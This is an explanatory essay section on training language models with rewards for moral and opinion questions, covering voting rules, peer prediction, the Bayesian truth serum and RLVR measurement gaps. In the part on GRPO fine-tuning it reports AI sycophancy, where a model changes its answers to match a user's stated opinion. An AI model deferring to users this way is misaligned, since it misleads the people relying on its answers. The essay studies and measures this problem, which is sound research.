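*Public Constitutional AI* (2024) also criticizes Delphi for giving verdicts without having reasons for them. Delphi answers "Can I kill a tyrant?" with "It's wrong." A model trained with RLVR would at least write some reasons, though they may have little to do with its verdict.

### Opinion as evidence of moral truth

Moral realists believe that moral claims can be true whether or not anyone agrees with them. A realist could treat people's opinions as evidence of these truths. Jiang and colleagues compare this to guessing the number of marbles in a jar, where averaging many guesses cancels out individual errors.

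A theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet shows when pooling opinions works for yes-or-no questions. If 101 people each have a 60 percent chance of being right, independently of one another, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If each has only a 40 percent chance, the majority will be right about 2 percent of the time. Pooling therefore helps if people do better than chance and don't share the same mistakes, but it can make the answer less reliable if they are usually wrong.

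Anyone could check the crowd's reliability by weighing Galton's ox, but no similar test exists for moral opinions. A moral realist could look for indirect evidence, such as agreement between people with very different interests and backgrounds. The immigration poll provides little such evidence because all the respondents are already citizens.

### Opinion as the only standard available

Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths independent of what people think. Jiang and colleagues write that, on this view, pooled opinions could be a first approximation of the material from which people construct morality. Opinions then have more authority, because there is no independent moral truth that could make them wrong.

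Even if morality depends on people's views, not every recorded answer is a good answer key. A respondent who said immigration should "decrease" might change their answer after learning how many immigrants arrive, or after noticing a conflict with another of their principles. If morality depends on people's considered views, developers should give respondents information and time to think before recording their answers, which ordinary polls don't do. Jiang and colleagues take no position on whether realists or anti-realists are right.

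### Voting and juries

People who disagree about immigration may still accept the result of a fair vote. Some researchers therefore look for a fair procedure instead of a correct answer. They draw on social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

The choice of procedure can change the answer key. Suppose everyone who chose "decrease" or "increase" in the immigration poll would accept "keep" as a second choice, and those who chose "keep" are evenly divided about their second choice. The table shows the result under four voting rules.

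| Rule | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Counts first choices only | "Decrease", with 48 percent |
| Instant runoff | Removes the least popular option and transfers its votes | "Keep", by 52 to 48 |
| Copeland | Compares the options in pairs | "Keep", which beats both others |
| Borda | Gives two points for a first choice and one for a second | "Keep", with 132 points per 100 voters to 112 for "decrease" |

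Exact-match training on these answers would favour "decrease", as plurality voting does, although most respondents would rather keep immigration at its present level than reduce it. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) cites a proof that standard RLHF implicitly uses a different voting rule, the Borda count.

Freedman proposes making the vote explicit. The system learns a separate reward model for each person and selects some of these models for a "jury". A language model writes several replies, each juror ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. People can inspect the votes and change the jury or the rule.

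Freedman tested this with simulated jurors, with values hand-picked to represent people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. When all 30 jurors came from the same century, the four rules in the table agreed in seven of nine cases. When the jury mixed all three centuries, they agreed on only one of three questions. On a question about marriage, plurality and instant runoff most often chose the reply that sixteenth-century juries preferred, while Borda and Copeland most often chose the twentieth-century favourite. Because the jurors were simulated, the experiment shows that the choice of rule can change the result, but not how often it would with real people.

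Under this approach, a program can verify that the system followed the procedure. People still have to decide who sits on the jury, which replies it considers and which voting rule it uses. No voting rule has every desirable property. Language models often produce near-identical replies, and Freedman mainly uses instant runoff because it prevents those replies from splitting the vote.

Another remaining problem is whether a reward model's prediction of a person's vote can legitimately count as that person's vote. The person never sees the replies and may not have agreed to have their vote predicted.

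### Leaving value questions unscored

Developers could also decline to reward answers to moral questions. Talat and colleagues would prefer AI systems to assist people and leave moral decisions to them. They compare such systems to seat belts, which make cars safer without understanding ethics. Liu, Shi and Sun take a milder position and would leave subjective tasks to RLHF. They warn that even when a program can check the answer, the reward usually captures only a narrow notion of quality.

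Leaving a question out of training doesn't make a model neutral about it. If a user asks about immigration, the model's answer will still be shaped by its pretraining and by whatever else developers rewarded. Developers could train it to decline such questions, but people also disagree about when an assistant should decline.

A compromise is to reward only the parts of an answer that have a suitable answer key. A program could check whether the model reports immigration figures and poll results accurately. People on each side could judge whether the model describes their position fairly. Those judgments would still be opinion labels, but they would come from people well placed to make them.

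Tests of moral ability have a similar weakness to the rewards. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models and found that the papers focus mainly on whether models match human judgments of carefully chosen scenarios. A model trained to match such judgments could do well on these tests without being able to reason about an unfamiliar case.

### Rewarding honesty without a known answer

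Other researchers have looked for ways to reward people for answering honestly when nobody can check their answers. The basic method, peer prediction, scores each person's answer by how well it predicts someone else's.

Suppose a program asks people whether a joke is offensive and pairs each person with another respondent. The program is given two probabilities in advance: the partner of someone who finds the joke offensive has a 70 percent chance of finding it offensive too, and the partner of someone who doesn't has a 40 percent chance. It therefore treats the answer "offensive" as a 70 percent forecast that the partner will say "offensive", and the answer "not offensive" as a 40 percent forecast that the partner will say "offensive". It then grades the forecast against the partner's answer with the Brier score.

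| The person's real opinion | Expected loss for saying "offensive" | Expected loss for saying "not offensive" |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive | **0.21** | 0.30 |
| Not offensive | 0.33 | **0.24** |

Honesty gives the lower expected loss in both cases, provided the partner is honest too. But the program needs the two percentages in advance, and they would rarely be available for a new question.

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, found a way around this. Respondents give their own answer and also predict how everyone else will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. A respondent who gives answer k receives

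ln(x_k / y_k) + Σ_j x_j ln(p_j / x_j),

where x_j is the actual share of people who gave answer j, p_j is the share that this respondent predicted, and y_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer k. The first part scores the answer and the second scores the prediction.

For example, 100 people say whether their country should admit more refugees. Forty say Yes and predict that 35 percent of people will say Yes. The other 60 say No and predict that 20 percent will say Yes. The geometric means of the predictions are 25 percent for Yes and 74 percent for No.

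| Respondent | Score for the answer | Score for the prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says Yes | ln(0.40 / 0.25) = +0.47 | −0.01 | +0.46 |
| Says No | ln(0.60 / 0.74) = −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.31 |

(The totals use unrounded figures.) The Yes answer earns more, although most people said No, because it was more common than people predicted.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. People who favour admitting more refugees will expect this view to be more common than opponents of it will. They will therefore expect the group to underestimate it, which makes an honest Yes their best answer even if they know they are in the minority. The incentive depends on what respondents expect beforehand, and a person who said No could not have known that Yes would score higher.

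The proof assumes a large group whose members start from the same beliefs about public opinion and update them in the same rational way. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to train language models, calls shared starting beliefs an unrealistic assumption and the biggest barrier to practical use. The assumption seems especially doubtful for immigration, where supporters and opponents may get their news from different sources.

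Even if the assumptions hold, the method rewards people for answering honestly, whether or not their answers are correct. In the example, "yes" won because people underestimated its support, which is no reason to think the country should admit more refugees.

### Using the truth serum in GRPO

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used Prelec's formula as a GRPO reward. They trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on 800 true-or-false questions, each accompanied by a user's stated opinion. They computed the reward without an answer key, treating the model's 64 answers to each question as if they came from 64 respondents.

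On 100 other questions, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23 to 4 percent. Accuracy when the user stated an opinion rose from 80 to 93 percent.

The truth serum may not have worked for the reason Prelec intended. The model had to predict what percentage of people would answer "true", but the program compared this prediction with the model's own 64 answers. A simpler method that uses no predictions and gives rare answers a higher reward also reduced sycophancy, while two versions of the truth serum designed for small groups did not. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the extra reward for rare answers, not the incentive to be truthful, produced the improvement, but they trained each version only once.

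They also point out that the formula cannot distinguish a model that always gives its honest answer from one that always gives the opposite, so training works only if the model starts out mostly honest. "Honest" means the answer the model tends to give when no user is influencing it, which may be wrong. On a question about immigration, this training might stop a model from deferring to the user but would leave the model's own political leaning in place.

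### Are the reported gains verifiable?

Claims about a model trained with verifiable rewards can still be unreliable. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, retested several published mathematics models under uniform conditions. Open-RS3-1.5B scored 30.9 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with a reported 46.7 percent. Most of the other differences were much smaller, and some models did better than reported. Tu and colleagues attribute the differences to changes in prompts, scoring methods and the number of attempts.

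Their results on unanswered questions are particularly relevant to values. On a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 unanswered, compared with 103 for a reasoning model of the same size and family trained with reinforcement learning. On the questions both models answered, accuracy was 12.5 percent for the Instruct model and 10.0 percent for the reasoning model. A third version, fine-tuned on another model's reasoning, left 102 unanswered, so fine-tuning can have the same effect as reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, also answered more questions than DeepSeek-V3, but it was more accurate than V3 on the questions both answered.

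An exact-match reward encourages a model to pick an option for every question. On the immigration question, a model that picks one of the three options at random receives an average reward of one third, while a model that explains why people disagree and declines to choose receives no reward. This is appropriate for a simulated survey respondent, but the explanation may be the better answer from an assistant giving advice. A higher score after training could partly mean that the model has stopped giving such explanations.

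Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard for reporting RLVR results. Researchers should give the trained model and its baseline the same number of attempts, repeat the evaluation with at least three random seeds, and report how often each model declines to answer and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. They should also check for memorized test questions and, if a judge model does the scoring, test whether rewording its instructions changes the scores. The evidence for these proposals comes from mathematics, code and factual questions, but they apply equally well to opinion data. Studies of opinion training would also need to state who supplied the answer key, when, and how the questions were worded, because a study could meet the whole standard even if its model matched an outdated poll of the wrong population.
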